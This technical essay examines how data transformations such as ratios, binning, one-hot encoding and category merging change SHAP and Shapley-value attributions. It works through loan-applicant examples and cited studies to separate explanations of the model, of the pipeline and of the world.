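# Whether explanations of transformed features describe the raw data

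## Raw variables, transformed features and what an attribution measures

Feature attribution techniques explain a single prediction of a model, such as one person's estimated risk of defaulting on a loan, by giving each input a number for how far it pushed the prediction up or down. Lenders, hospitals and public agencies use these numbers to justify decisions to the people concerned and to guide the staff who review them. But the model's inputs are seldom the raw data. Software first sorts ages into brackets, replaces an occupation with a row of yes/no columns, divides one amount by another or averages a month of sensor readings. The attribution then describes the bracket, column, quotient or average. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, points out that people still read it as a statement about the underlying age or income, and that explanations rarely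 come with a note of the processing.

Suppose an applicant pays $2,000 a month on her debts and earns $5,000 a month before tax. The lender's model receives these amounts only as their quotient, 0.40. This is her debt-to-income ratio, which the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) defines in *What is a debt-to-income ratio?* as all monthly debt payments divided by gross monthly income. The lender refuses the loan and tells her that the ratio raised her estimated risk. She asks whether her debt or her income was responsible, and the lender has no ready answer. A household with $4,000 of monthly payments and $10,000 of monthly income has the same ratio and, all else being equal, gets the same estimate.

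The case is ordinary. The official sample notices for refusing credit in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* list "Excessive obligations in relation to income" separately from "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". A creditor who ticks the first reason need not describe how or why that factor counted against the applicant.

### From the record to the model

A raw variable is a quantity in the form in which a person or an instrument first recorded it: the payments and the income on the application form, an age in years, a voltage. The letter x stands for all the raw variables of one case. A transformed feature is a quantity that software computes from raw variables and hands to the model. The letter z stands for the transformed features and T for the transformation, so that z = T(x). The model proper, g, turns z into a prediction. Transformation and model together form the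 pipeline, f:

f(x) = g(T(x))

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, build their predictors in this form and hold T fixed after training. Fixing T matters because it often contains quantities that depend on the training data, such as the edges of the brackets or the mean that a scaling step subtracts. Which data count as "raw" is partly a convention, since an income figure may itself be the sum of several payslips. For explaining a decision, the useful place to draw the line is at a record that the person concerned can recognise and compare with her own papers.

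Three kinds of transformation matter here, and they do different things to the record.

An invertible transformation of one variable loses no information. For example, anyone can recover an income exactly from its logarithm or from its value in thousands of dollars.

A many-to-one transformation gives different raw inputs the same value. People aged 31 and 38 both fall in the bracket "30 to 39", and a mean heart rate of 80 may come from a steady pulse or from one that swings between 60 and 100. Analyzing z alone cannot recover these differences.

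A mixing transformation combines several variables into one feature, such as a ratio or a principal component. Principal components are weighted sums of the variables, with weights chosen so that the first few sums capture as much of the variation in the data as possible. Mixing does not always destroy information, since anyone who has the weights can turn a complete set of principal components back into the original variables. But a single component does not correspond to any single variable. The applicant's ratio mixes two amounts and also loses information, because many pairs of amounts give the same ratio.

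### Attributions, baselines and the Shapley value

An attribution is a number that says how much one input contributed to one prediction. For a linear model, which sums weighted inputs β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, the obvious attribution for input i is its term, βᵢxᵢ. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, show that this implicitly compares the input with zero, whose meaning can be arbitrary. In their example, a linear model uses height, weight and gender. Gender's attribution for a man is 0 if men are coded as 0, but −10 if men are coded as 1 and the model is adjusted to keep every prediction the same. Comparing him with the average person instead gives the same attribution under both codings. Every attribution therefore needs an explicit baseline, the reference input or set of inputs with which the method compares the case being explained.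 For the loan, the baseline could be a typical applicant with a ratio of 0.25.

A baseline does not fully determine an attribution when inputs interact, because the effect of changing one input depends on which others have already changed. Suppose that the lender's model also uses the number of recent credit inquiries, and that it puts the baseline applicant's risk of default at 10 per cent. Changing only her ratio to the real applicant's value raises the estimate to 16 per cent, changing only her inquiries raises it to 12, and changing both raises it to 22. If the ratio changes first, the ratio and the inquiries each account for 6 of the 12 added points. If the inquiries change first, they account for 2 and the ratio for 10. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, averages each input's contribution over all orders.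 It credits the ratio with 8 points and the inquiries with 4.

In symbols, let n be the number of inputs, and let v(S) be the prediction when only the inputs in the set S have their actual values and the rest count as absent. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all n! orders of the inputs and S is, for each order, the set of inputs that come before i. Many orders share the same S. Most papers therefore sum over sets instead and give each set the weight |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!, which is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The number of sets doubles with each further input, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical. SHAP, the family of methods that Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, is mostly a collection of ways to estimate these values.

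Shapley values satisfy efficiency, which means that the attributions of all inputs sum to the prediction minus the baseline prediction. In the example, 8 + 4 = 22 − 10. Along any single order, the steps lead from the baseline prediction to the actual one, so they sum to the difference, and averaging over orders leaves that sum unchanged.

The 8 points and the 4 points add up to the full 12, so debt and income get no separate points. A lender who wants figures for those two must split the 8 points between them, and 8 and 0, 5 and 3, or 12 and −4 all give the right total. The Netherlands eScience Center, a Dutch institute for research software, warns in a blog post against converting the SHAP values of processed features into values for the original features, because the results will probably no longer add up. That is sound advice, but a conversion that does add up can be just as arbitrary.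 To get a defensible split, the lender has to apply the formula to f, with debt and income as the players.

The analyst must also choose how to fill in absent inputs. Drawing their values from the data independently of the present inputs gives the marginal, or interventional, Shapley value, but can produce combinations that never occur in reality. The conditional, or observational, Shapley value instead uses values that plausibly occur with the present inputs.

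In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey with a reporting checklist, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that the two ways of filling in absent inputs agree only when the inputs are statistically independent. Debts, incomes and credit histories are not independent, so a "SHAP value" for such data is ambiguous unless its author says how the absent inputs were filled in.

### Three questions about one explanation

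Someone who asks whether to trust an explanation may be asking any of three things:

1. Is it right about how the model g uses the transformed features z?
2. Is it right about how the pipeline f depends on the raw variables x?
3. Is it right about the relations in the world that produced the data?

The lender's statement about the ratio can be a good answer about g, but this isn't guaranteed, since SHAP software usually works from samples. Hwang, Lee and colleagues show two runs of the same procedure on the same model for a credit applicant whom the model rejected with high confidence. The top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, and savings, checking account and credit history in the other. A larger sample can reduce this kind of error, but it doesn't answer the applicant's question, which was about f.

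The computation is g(T(x)) whether the analyst explains f or g, but the choice determines whether the attributions go to x or to z. In Patel's study of census data, for instance, a model of income starts from 12 columns, which become 106 after one-hot encoding replaces each categorical column with a yes/no column for each possible value. Patel attributes to x, so a person's occupation gets one attribution instead of the 15 it would get at z. Hwang, Lee and colleagues also attribute to x, partly for this reason and partly because varying the yes/no columns one by one produces inputs in which a person belongs to several mutually exclusive categories at once. Neither choice is more faithful to the model, but a developer who suspects that the transformation produced a wrong column needs attributions to z.

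The third question is about the world outside the computer. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) formally separates that world from the algorithm by using different symbols for an object's true features and the numbers that go into the algorithm. The numbers cause the output in a technical sense, and an analyst can learn how by changing them, without knowing what causes what in the outside world. In the paper's diagram, each true feature determines a separate input. A debt-to-income ratio, however, depends on two true features, so setting it to 0.25 doesn't correspond to any particular change in the applicant's circumstances, because she might have paid off a loan or got a rise.

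Janzing and colleagues conclude that conditional filling is a mistake, and they illustrate this with a small example. A function returns its first input and ignores its second. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two always match in the data. When both are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is ½, so there is a difference of ½ to divide between the inputs. Marginal filling assigns all of it to the first input. Conditional filling assigns ¼ to each, because knowing the second input is enough to infer the first, so the input that the function ignores gets half the credit.

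Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that whether that is an error depends on what the reader wants to know. Attributions can be true to the model, describing the trained function, or true to the data, reflecting correlations among the variables, including those the function leaves out. In one test, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Conditional values still gave body mass index some of the credit because it correlates with the model's inputs. This might help an auditor looking for a hidden stand-in for a forbidden variable, but someone trying to change the model's output would waste time on body mass index.

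They ran one experiment for each side. For the model's side, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, and ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional values. Then they set the features to their averages one after another, in the order of each ranking, up to ten. The predicted odds of default fell much faster under the marginal ranking. The test favored that ranking, because for a linear score the marginal value of an input is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the input's average, and this is exactly the amount by which the score moves when the input is set to its average. Still, the experiment gives a concrete example of the benefit of being "true to the model", which is that the values predict what happens when someone edits the inputs.

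For the case where an explanation should describe the data, they used measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They simulated a drug response as the summed activity of 40 genes chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal one because it also gave credit to genes the lasso had dropped. Marginal values did as well once the lasso was replaced with an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. So an apparent difference between explanation methods can come partly from the choice of model. Even the better ranking reflects correlation, so a biologist still needs an experiment or a causal assumption to learn which genes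 affect the response.

This distinction separates the third question from the other two, but it doesn't separate those two from each other, since "the model" may mean g or f. An analyst who runs SHAP on a table of ratios and brackets gets, at best, values that are true to g. The usual software settings are consistent with this. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used software such as TreeSHAP, the version for decision-tree models, fill absent inputs marginally by default.

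Chen, Janizek and colleagues suggest re-expressing a model in terms of independent underlying factors. If analysts could do this, marginal and conditional values would coincide, which would settle the argument about absent inputs and remove the choice between explaining the model and explaining the data. But such factors will often be mixtures of the recorded variables, so the applicant would receive attributions for quantities even further from the figures on her payslip.

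### What the reader of an explanation loses

Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, drew on projects in five fields, from child welfare to satellite monitoring, and concluded that models "are only as interpretable as their features". In one project, security analysts found the original network logs more useful than the model's features. People affected by a decision, unlike the analysts, seldom know the field or the software, and Zytek and colleagues expect them to need an explanation mainly to understand the decision or challenge it.

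An applicant can check the lender's reason only against what she knows, which is her payments and her income. If the lender's file still contains a car loan that she paid off last year, the error is in one raw entry, and a reason that cites the ratio of payments to income does not direct her to it. The decision is even harder to contest when the dispute is over the choice of feature. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, treat explanations as the basis on which a rejected applicant can challenge or reverse a refusal, and then imagine a lender who regroups ages into two brackets so that age looks less important. An applicant who receives only the final list of reasons cannot detect this regrouping.

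She can act on her debt or, with more difficulty, her income, but she can change the ratio only by changing one of them. The ratio is a mild case because its formula is simple. If the lender tells her the formula, she can work out how paying off the car loan would change the ratio. She could not do the same with the third principal component of forty account variables, however precisely the lender reported its attribution.

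## Which transformations leave an attribution unchanged

A lender's software might replace an applicant's income with its logarithm, or their occupation with a row of yes/no columns, before passing the data to the model. Taking the logarithm can leave every attribution unchanged, but splitting occupation into columns usually changes the attributions unless the analyst groups the columns back into one feature before computing them.

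### Rescaling each variable separately

Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2022), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, prove when a change of scale makes no difference. Let the transformation act on each variable separately, so that zᵢ = Tᵢ(xᵢ), and let every Tᵢ be invertible. Let f and g be one function written in two sets of coordinates, so that f(x) = g(T(x)) and g(z) = f(T⁻¹(z)). Then, for every i,

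φᵢ(f, x) = φᵢ(g, z)

An income of $5,000 gets the same attribution whether the table lists it in dollars, in thousands of dollars or as a logarithm.

The Shapley formula depends on the model only through v(S), the average prediction with the variables in S held fixed, so the attributions stay the same if every v(S) does. Fixing an income at $5,000 selects the same cases as fixing its logarithm at log 5,000. With conditional filling, which Amoukou and colleagues use throughout, both values also carry the same information about the absent variables. The average therefore runs over the same cases with the same weights, and f and g agree on each case. With marginal filling, v(S) also stays the same, because drawing an income at random and taking its logarithm is equivalent to drawing a logarithm at random from the transformed table.

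In a linear score, the marginal value of income is β(x − μ). Switching from dollars to thousands of dollars divides x − μ by 1,000 and multiplies β by 1,000, so the product stays the same. The coefficient β does change with the units, which is one reason coefficients are poor measures of importance.

The baseline has to go through the transformation too. Take two applicants who earn $2,000 and $8,000 a month. Their average income is $5,000, but the average of their logarithms corresponds to $4,000. An analyst who uses "the average applicant" as a single baseline on both scales therefore compares the case with two different people, and the attributions will differ for that reason alone. Averaging predictions over a sample of baseline applicants avoids the problem, since the sample contains the same people on either scale.

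Amoukou and colleagues allow a variable to be a vector. If the two coordinates of an address count as one player, the analyst can rotate the map without changing that player's value. The invariance result no longer applies when each coordinate is a separate player, because a rotation mixes the two. Principal components and ratios raise the same difficulty because they also mix separate players.

### Re-expressing a model and refitting it

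The proof requires f and g to be the same function. A developer who takes logarithms and retrains will generally get a different one, as Amoukou and colleagues note before stating their result. For example, linear regression on income gives an extra $1,000 the same effect at every income level, while linear regression on log income gives every doubling the same effect. Even a change of units can produce a different function. The lasso penalises large coefficients, and income in thousands of dollars needs a coefficient 1,000 times as large as income in dollars to give the same predictions.

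If a developer runs SHAP before and after such a change and sees income drop in the ranking, the theorem doesn't imply that SHAP is at fault, because she has explained two different models. To test whether the explanation itself depends on the scale, she would have to keep the first model and give it incomes recovered from the logarithms.

This condition holds automatically for the applicant, because she asks about the pipeline f, which is by definition the lender's model re-expressed in raw variables. If T rescales each variable separately and invertibly, a correct attribution for the logarithm of her income is also a correct attribution for her income. In that case, the first two of the three questions about an explanation, the one about g and the one about f, have the same answer.

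With marginal filling, the attribution stays the same even if T loses information, provided that T treats each variable separately. Suppose the model receives only an age bracket, such as "30 to 39". The pipeline's prediction for age 38 is the same as the model's prediction for that bracket, and drawing a random age and then looking up its bracket is the same as drawing a random bracket. Every v(S) is therefore the same for the pipeline and the model, so age gets the same value as the bracket. Conditional filling breaks this equality, because an exact age of 38 can be better evidence about a person's income than the bracket is. The result doesn't cover training a new model on brackets instead of ages, because that changes the function.

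### When one variable becomes several columns

A categorical feature such as occupation or housing status has no scale to change. Most models need numbers, so software usually applies either one-hot encoding, which creates a yes/no column for each category, or dummy encoding, which omits one of those columns because the others determine it. Both are invertible, since the columns together identify the category. But they replace one feature with several, and the Shapley formula depends on which features are treated as players, so the attribution can change.

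To get one attribution for a one-hot encoded categorical variable, people usually compute a value for each of its columns and add them up. Seldon's *Handling categorical variables with KernelSHAP*, from the documentation of a Python library that includes SHAP, shows how to do this for census data in which 12 variables have become 49 columns. For tree models, there was little alternative to this for a long time. Laberge and Pequignot (2022) noted in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* that the SHAP library did not support treating one-hot columns as a unit, and they published code that does.

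A small example shows what goes wrong with the sum. An applicant rents her home and has recently missed a payment. Let X be 1 if a person has missed a payment and 0 otherwise. Housing status has two categories, renter (a) and owner (b), and the software encodes it in two columns, Zₐ and Z_b. The model is

g = X · Zₐ · (1 − Z_b)

The model outputs 1 for renters who missed a payment and 0 for everyone else. The applicant has X = 1, Zₐ = 1 and Z_b = 0. The baseline is an owner with no missed payment, so X = 0, Zₐ = 0 and Z_b = 1.

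Laberge and Pequignot define a game that fits such a comparison between two people, in which v(S) is the prediction for an input that takes the columns in S from the applicant and the rest from the baseline. Here v(S) is 1 if all three columns come from the applicant and 0 otherwise. In any order, the last column to change gets all the credit. Each column comes last in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3 when the credit is averaged over the orders. The two housing columns together get 2/3, and the missed payment gets 1/3.

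If we treat housing as one player whose two columns always change together, only two orders remain. Each player comes last in one of them, so housing and the missed payment each get 1/2. The unencoded model gives the same result. It outputs 1 only if two conditions both hold, and Laberge and Pequignot find 1/2 for each input of such a function. A lender who adds up the two columns' attributions would tell the applicant that her housing counted twice as much as her missed payment, although the model's output depends equally on both.

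The three-player game evaluates eight inputs, and four of them cannot occur. An input describes someone who is both a renter and an owner if Zₐ has changed but Z_b has not, and someone who is neither if Z_b has changed but Zₐ has not. No training example constrains a model's output for these impossible inputs, but those outputs affect the attribution. The table compares three formulas that differ only on impossible applicants.

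| Model | X | Zₐ | Z_b | Housing, summed | Housing, as one player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X · Zₐ · (1 − Z_b) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| X · Zₐ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| X · (1 − Z_b · (1 − Zₐ)) | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

No test on real people could tell these models apart, but the summed value for housing ranges from 1/3 to 2/3.

### Grouping the columns

The second proposition of Amoukou and colleagues covers this case in general. They take a model with one numerical variable X and one category Z, and re-express it with dummy columns in place of Z. When all the columns are treated as a single player, their Shapley value equals that of Z in the original model, and the Shapley value of X is also unchanged. As with logarithms, this holds because knowing all the columns is the same as knowing the category. Knowing only some of them gives partial knowledge of the category,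 which does not arise in the original game.

Efficiency makes the attributions add up to the same total whether or not the analyst groups the columns, so any error in the category's summed value is offset by an equal and opposite error across the other variables. In the example, housing gains 1/6 and the missed payment loses 1/6, so checking the total cannot reveal the mistake.

Impossible inputs don't explain all of the error, because the sum of the housing columns' attributions is still wrong under conditional filling, which never produces such inputs. Suppose that missed payments and housing are independent and that each of their values is equally common. The average prediction is 1/4, so there is 3/4 to divide. With two players, housing and the missed payment get 3/8 each. With three players, the missed payment gets 5/12 and the housing columns get 1/6 each, or 1/3 in total, so the sum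 is now too small rather than too large. Either column alone reveals the category, so whichever comes first in an order adds all the information about housing. The missed payment therefore comes after that information more often than it does with two players, and more often gets the credit for completing the combination.

If a model has several encoded categorical features, the analyst must group the columns of all of them at once, with one group per feature. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) defines the grouped value this way, dividing all the columns into groups and applying the ordinary Shapley formula with the groups as players. It distinguishes this value from an older one in game theory, in which one group plays against individuals. If the analyst grouped the occupation columns but left the education columns as separate players, occupation's value would come from a game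 that still differs from the original.

Seldon also compares grouping with explaining the raw categories directly, with the encoding step treated as part of the model. For 26 people from the census data, both methods ranked the 12 variables identically. The attributions differed slightly because the software estimates them from samples. Theory predicts this agreement, so the test mainly confirms that the code works.

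Grouping also reduces computation. Twelve players form 4,096 sets, whereas 49 form more than 560 trillion. Redelmeier, Jullum and Aas (2020), in *Explaining predictive models with mixed features using Shapley values and conditional inference trees*, treat this growth as the main drawback of one-hot encoding. They fill in absent inputs without encoding. For each set of present variables, they fit a decision tree to predict the absent ones, then draw the missing values from the training cases in the same leaf as the person being explained. These trees accept categories directly, and the draws come from real cases, so the filled-in values never make someone both a renter and an owner.

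More broadly, Jullum and colleagues suggest reporting one value for each data source when a developer has built many features from a few sources. This works if every feature comes from a single source. But the debt-to-income ratio belongs to both the debt group and the income group, so no grouping of columns can separate the two.

### The Owen value

A grouped value gives one number for the whole category, which is what the applicant needs. A developer may want to know which column produced it, for example because one rare occupation seems to be causing a strange prediction. The Owen value gives each column its own value, and these add up to the grouped value.

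Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) recommend it for this purpose in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, and call adding up the Shapley values of encoded columns "a common misconception". They first show that, when whole groups of columns are the players, every v(S) equals its counterpart in the unencoded model. They then prove that the Owen values of a category's columns add up to the category's marginal Shapley value. Their result parallels that of Amoukou and colleagues but concerns marginal filling, so the two papers together cover both ways of filling in absent inputs.

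Unlike the ordinary Shapley value, the Owen value averages only over orders in which the columns of each group are adjacent. In the housing example, this rules out the two orders in which X comes between Zₐ and Z_b. Of the four that remain, X comes last in two, Zₐ in one and Z_b in one. The Owen values are therefore 1/2 for the missed payment and 1/4 for each housing column, for a housing total of 1/2.

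In symbols, let there be m groups, let column i belong to a group of s columns, and write

Owᵢ = Σ_R Σ_K [ |R|!(m − |R| − 1)!/m! ] · [ |K|!(s − |K| − 1)!/s! ] · [ v(Q ∪ K ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ K) ]

Here R runs over all sets of other groups, Q contains all the columns of the groups in R, and K runs over all sets of other columns in i's own group. The first weight is the Shapley weight for an order of the groups, and the second is the Shapley weight for an order of the columns within the group. Each of the other groups is either wholly present or wholly absent, so only i's own group can be partly present.

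That last feature limits what a developer can conclude from the individual values. To divide housing's share, the formula still evaluates the model on people who both rent and own, so the division depends on the model's predictions for them. The model X · Zₐ makes the same predictions about real people, but its Owen values are 1/2 for Zₐ and 0 for Z_b instead of 1/4 each, though their total is still 1/2.

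The division within a group also depends on the chosen rule. Filom and colleagues mention an alternative to the Owen value, the two-step Shapley value, which gives each group the same total. It first divides the group's value on its own, then shares the rest of the total equally among the members. For X · Zₐ, it assigns 1/4 to Z_b, even though Z_b is not in the formula. With marginal filling, the Owen value gives nothing to a column missing from the formula, because such a column does not change any v(S).

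### How often summing changes the explanation

Amoukou and colleagues measured the difference on an artificial model with three numerical variables and one categorical variable with three values. The model is linear, but its coefficients depend on the category. The first variable's coefficient is 1 in category a, −5 in category b and 6 in category c. For one observation in category a, the category's summed value had a different sign under one-hot encoding than under dummy encoding, and the sign was often wrong compared with the unencoded model. A wrong sign can make a category that raised a prediction appear to have lowered it. Across a further 1,000 observations, the errors could be very large in almost every case, and dummy encoding did much worse than one-hot encoding.

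This is a hard test because the category affects the prediction only by changing the effects of the other variables. It proves that signs can flip, but doesn't show how often they do in ordinary models.

In *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, an earlier preprint of the same work, Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021) trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on census records. The model predicted income from marital status, type of employer, race and education, and was right in 86 per cent of test cases. They ranked the four variables for 5,000 randomly chosen people, once by summed values and once by grouped values, and the two rankings differed for 10 per cent of them. For one of these people, a married local-government employee with at most four years of schooling, education was important by the summed value but unimportant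 by the grouped value.

The 10 per cent figure from the census data measures how often two procedures disagreed when run with widely used software, not how often the sum would misrank variables if everyone computed exact values. Amoukou and colleagues calculated both sets of values with the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP, which estimates the effect of absent inputs from the number of training cases in each branch of a tree. Their simulations show that these estimates can be far from the exact conditional values when variables are correlated. Filom and colleagues add that the estimates depend on how a tree arranges its splits. They built two trees that compute the same function, yet the algorithm ranks the features differently for each. Amoukou and colleagues expect the 10 per cent figure to vary with the data. Still, a disagreement of that size would matter to a lender that reports the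 top few reasons for each refusal.

### When summing is harmless

If the software encodes a two-valued category in one column, there is nothing to sum, and the encoding is a separate invertible map like any other.

With more columns, the summed attributions equal the grouped value if the model is additive across the original variables, meaning that it adds up one term for housing, one for occupation and so on, with no interaction between them. The housing columns then affect only the housing term, and their steps add up to the full change in that term whatever the order. Additivity is enough with marginal filling, but conditional filling also requires the groups to be statistically independent, because otherwise a housing column can be credited for what it reveals about income. Jullum and colleagues prove the conditional version and warn that practical cases rarely meet both conditions.

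Their simulations used a linear model and ten normally distributed features in three or five groups. The difference between the summed and grouped values grew as the correlation between features increased. But it stayed small when the correlation was 0.87 within groups and weak between them, so strong correlation within groups had little effect by itself. This is reassuring for encoded categories, whose columns always depend on one another.

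Additivity is sufficient to leave the attribution unchanged, but some interactions also leave it unchanged. When an effect requires several players together, the Shapley value splits it equally among them. If the effect requires a missed payment and one housing column, as in X · Zₐ, each variable gets half whether or not the analyst groups the housing columns. If it requires a missed payment and two housing columns, housing gets two thirds when the analyst sums the columns' separate attributions, but half when the analyst groups the columns. Decision trees easily produce effects that require two housing columns, since a path that splits on "owner", then "lives with parents" and then "missed payment" makes the outcome depend on both at once.

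Jullum and colleagues report a simulation result that seems to contradict this. They found a large gap for a nonlinear model with independent features, although each of its interactions joins just two features from different groups. By the argument above, the exact values must be equal for this model. The gap probably comes from sampling error, because they estimated each average from 1,000 random draws.

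Whether a model is additive can depend on the scale of its output. Seldon's census example uses logistic regression, which adds up its terms to obtain the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of a high income divided by the probability of a low one. Summing is exact if the software averages log-odds over the baseline sample. The example instead averages the probabilities and converts the result to log-odds, so the sum is only an approximation even on the log-odds scale. If the analyst explains the probability itself, the variables interact, because the same increase in log-odds changes a probability of 50 per cent much more than one of 95 per cent. The summed and grouped values can then differ, even though the model is additive in log-odds.

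## How binning, merging and scaling change reported importance

The classical way to build a credit scorecard starts with binning, which sorts each continuous variable into ranges. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) gives the usual reasons for this step. Binning keeps a variable's behaviour stable over time, makes the scorecard easier to interpret and prepares the data for the next step, in which software replaces each bin with a number that reflects how well the bin separates people who default from people who repay.

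If a model always receives age brackets, the bracket and the exact age have the same marginal Shapley value. But the reported importance of age can change greatly when a developer retrains a model on brackets instead of exact ages, or when an analyst bins the data only for the explanation.

### What a bin hides

Equal-width bins each cover the same span of values, while equal-count bins, the default in the widely used Python library scikit-learn, each hold about the same number of cases. Ages in the census data in Patel's study range from 17 to 90, and about two thirds of the people are under 44. Three equal-width bins therefore put everyone under 41.3 together. Three equal-count bins divide the younger people more finely but put everyone from 44 to 90 together.

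A model that receives only the equal-count bin can't distinguish a 45-year-old from an 80-year-old, but it can treat a 43-year-old very differently from a 45-year-old because a bin edge lies between them. If the model requires a number, the software must use one age to represent the whole bin. Patel used the midpoint, so the model received a 45-year-old's age as 67.

Hwang, Bell and colleagues illustrate how binning affects an explanation with four imaginary loan applicants: Ann, who is 30, Bob and Dan, who are both 40, and Cat, who is 50. To put numbers on their example, suppose the lender's score rises by 0.1 for every year of age. The average age is 40, so the marginal value of Ann's age is 0.1 × (30 − 40) = −1.0. If the ages are then binned into "below 50" and "50 and above", and each age is replaced by the median of its bin, Ann's age becomes 40 and the average becomes 42.5. The marginal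 value of her age is now 0.1 × (40 − 42.5) = −0.25.

| Applicant | Exact age | Attribution to age | Age after binning | Attribution to age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30 | −1.00 | 40 | −0.25 |
| Bob | 40 | 0 | 40 | −0.25 |
| Cat | 50 | +1.00 | 50 | +0.75 |
| Dan | 40 | 0 | 40 | −0.25 |

An attribution measures how far a value is from what is usual. Ann's exact age is unusual among the four people, but three of the four fall in her bin, so binning reduces the credit her age gets. Binning can also increase credit, as it does for Bob, whose age is exactly average and got no credit before binning.

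In the original example, the model refuses Ann and approves Bob, who have the same level of education. Their inputs differ only in age. After binning, their inputs are identical, so no function of those inputs could refuse one and approve the other. The smaller attribution can't explain why the lender refused Ann, because the binned data no longer contain the age difference that led to her refusal.

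### Retraining on binned data

Hwang, Bell and colleagues tested real models on two tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, using records from Virginia. ACS Income uses eight variables for 46,144 people to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. ACS Public Coverage uses 16 variables for 25,524 people to predict whether a person has public health insurance. The researchers used XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, and explained the predictions with SHAP.

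One set of experiments binned age in the training data and trained a new model for each set of bins. On ACS Income, the average weight of age rose with the number of bins, and age moved closer to the top of the average ranking. The share of people for whom age was the most important feature also rose substantially. Equal-width and equal-count bins both produced this pattern. For some people, training on five or ten bins instead of exact ages moved age by as many as 20 places in the ranking. Where age ranked first with exact ages, it often fell by three to five places.

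The data have only eight variables, so a shift of 20 places must come from ranking one-hot columns separately, so that each occupation or marital status has its own place. Many of these columns have attributions close to zero, and a small change in the weight of age can move it past a dozen of them. The falls of three to five places from the top are better evidence of a difference that a reader would notice.

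But a fall in the ranking can reflect a real change in the model. A model trained only on whether someone is above or below a certain age has less information about age than one trained on age in years, and it may rely more on working hours or marital status instead. If the new model uses age less, a lower attribution is correct. Hwang, Bell and colleagues explain the trend in much the same way, saying that more bins obscure age less. The headline figure of 20 places comes from these retrained models, so it shows that feature engineering changes models and their explanations together, not that SHAP misdescribed any of the models.

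Sampling noise may account for some of the smaller shifts. Hwang, Lee and colleagues later compared how much explanations disagreed after retraining the model and after drawing a new background sample for SHAP. On their larger datasets, including ACS Income, the new background sample generally caused more disagreement. They used SHAP estimators that rely on samples of 100 background cases, and an exact calculation for trees would avoid much of this noise. The earlier study does not report rerunning an unchanged explanation, so it gives no baseline for judging a shift of one or two places.

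The changes also varied across the population. Rankings were most volatile in the third equal-width bin, and the shifts differed between people the model classified correctly and those it misclassified. An average over everyone can therefore look stable while the explanations for one age group change considerably.

### Merging categories

Merging is the counterpart of binning for variables without an order. The survey records eight categories of race, and analysts often combine the small ones. Hwang, Bell and colleagues started from four categories (White, Black, Asian and Other) and retrained the ACS Income model with one category kept separate and the rest combined. To get a single weight for race, they added up the weights of its encoded columns, which doesn't always give the same result as treating race as one variable.

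Every such merger lowered the average weight of race. Merging all categories except White lowered the average only slightly, but drastically reduced the share of people for whom race ranked first. Merging all categories except Asian sharply reduced both. Among the few people for whom race still ranked first, its average weight was higher than before. An auditor who looked only at the overall average would miss these people.

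Combining White with Black, and Asian with Other, had even larger effects. Race became far less important on both tasks, and its importance fell close to zero on Public Coverage. Hwang, Bell and colleagues suspect that being White is a strong signal by itself, and that merging White with another group dilutes it. If the model's predictions are above average for one of White and Black people and below average for the other, the merged group will be near the average and race will seem irrelevant to both.

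The paper presents this second set of mergers as different descriptions of an unchanged model. That is hard to interpret for race, because a model trained with separate columns for White and Black has no input that means "White or Black". The paper's formal definition instead has the model trained on the transformed data, so the near-zero weight may partly describe a different model. Age avoids the missing-input problem, because a typical age can stand in for a bin.

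### One model, two explanations

The study's clearest example is one person from ACS Income. With the person's exact age, SHAP gave age a weight of 0.99 and ranked it first. Hwang, Bell and colleagues then divided the ages into 12 equal-width bins, replaced each age with the median of its bin, and ran SHAP again on the same model. Age's weight fell to 0.37 and its rank fell to fifth. In a second example, from Public Coverage, a 22-year-old's age went from important to negligible.

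Binning ages changes the data being explained, while the model and the explanation method stay the same. Patel (2026) shows this for KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model. KernelSHAP fills in absent inputs from a background sample, and the model receives exactly the same inputs whether the ages are binned before or after this step. The result is therefore an accurate explanation of the original model's prediction for a person of a slightly different age, compared with a background sample whose ages have also changed. Patel computed the attributions both ways for 12 people under two sets of bins and found no difference.

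For the person from ACS Income, a small change in age was therefore enough to remove more than half of the weight. If the ages run from 17 to 94, the range that Hwang, Bell and colleagues use elsewhere in the study, each of the 12 bins is about six and a half years wide, so the median was at most that far from the person's real age. The background ages moved by similarly small amounts. A model's output can change sharply with age in some ranges, particularly if the model consists of decision trees, whose outputs jump at their thresholds.

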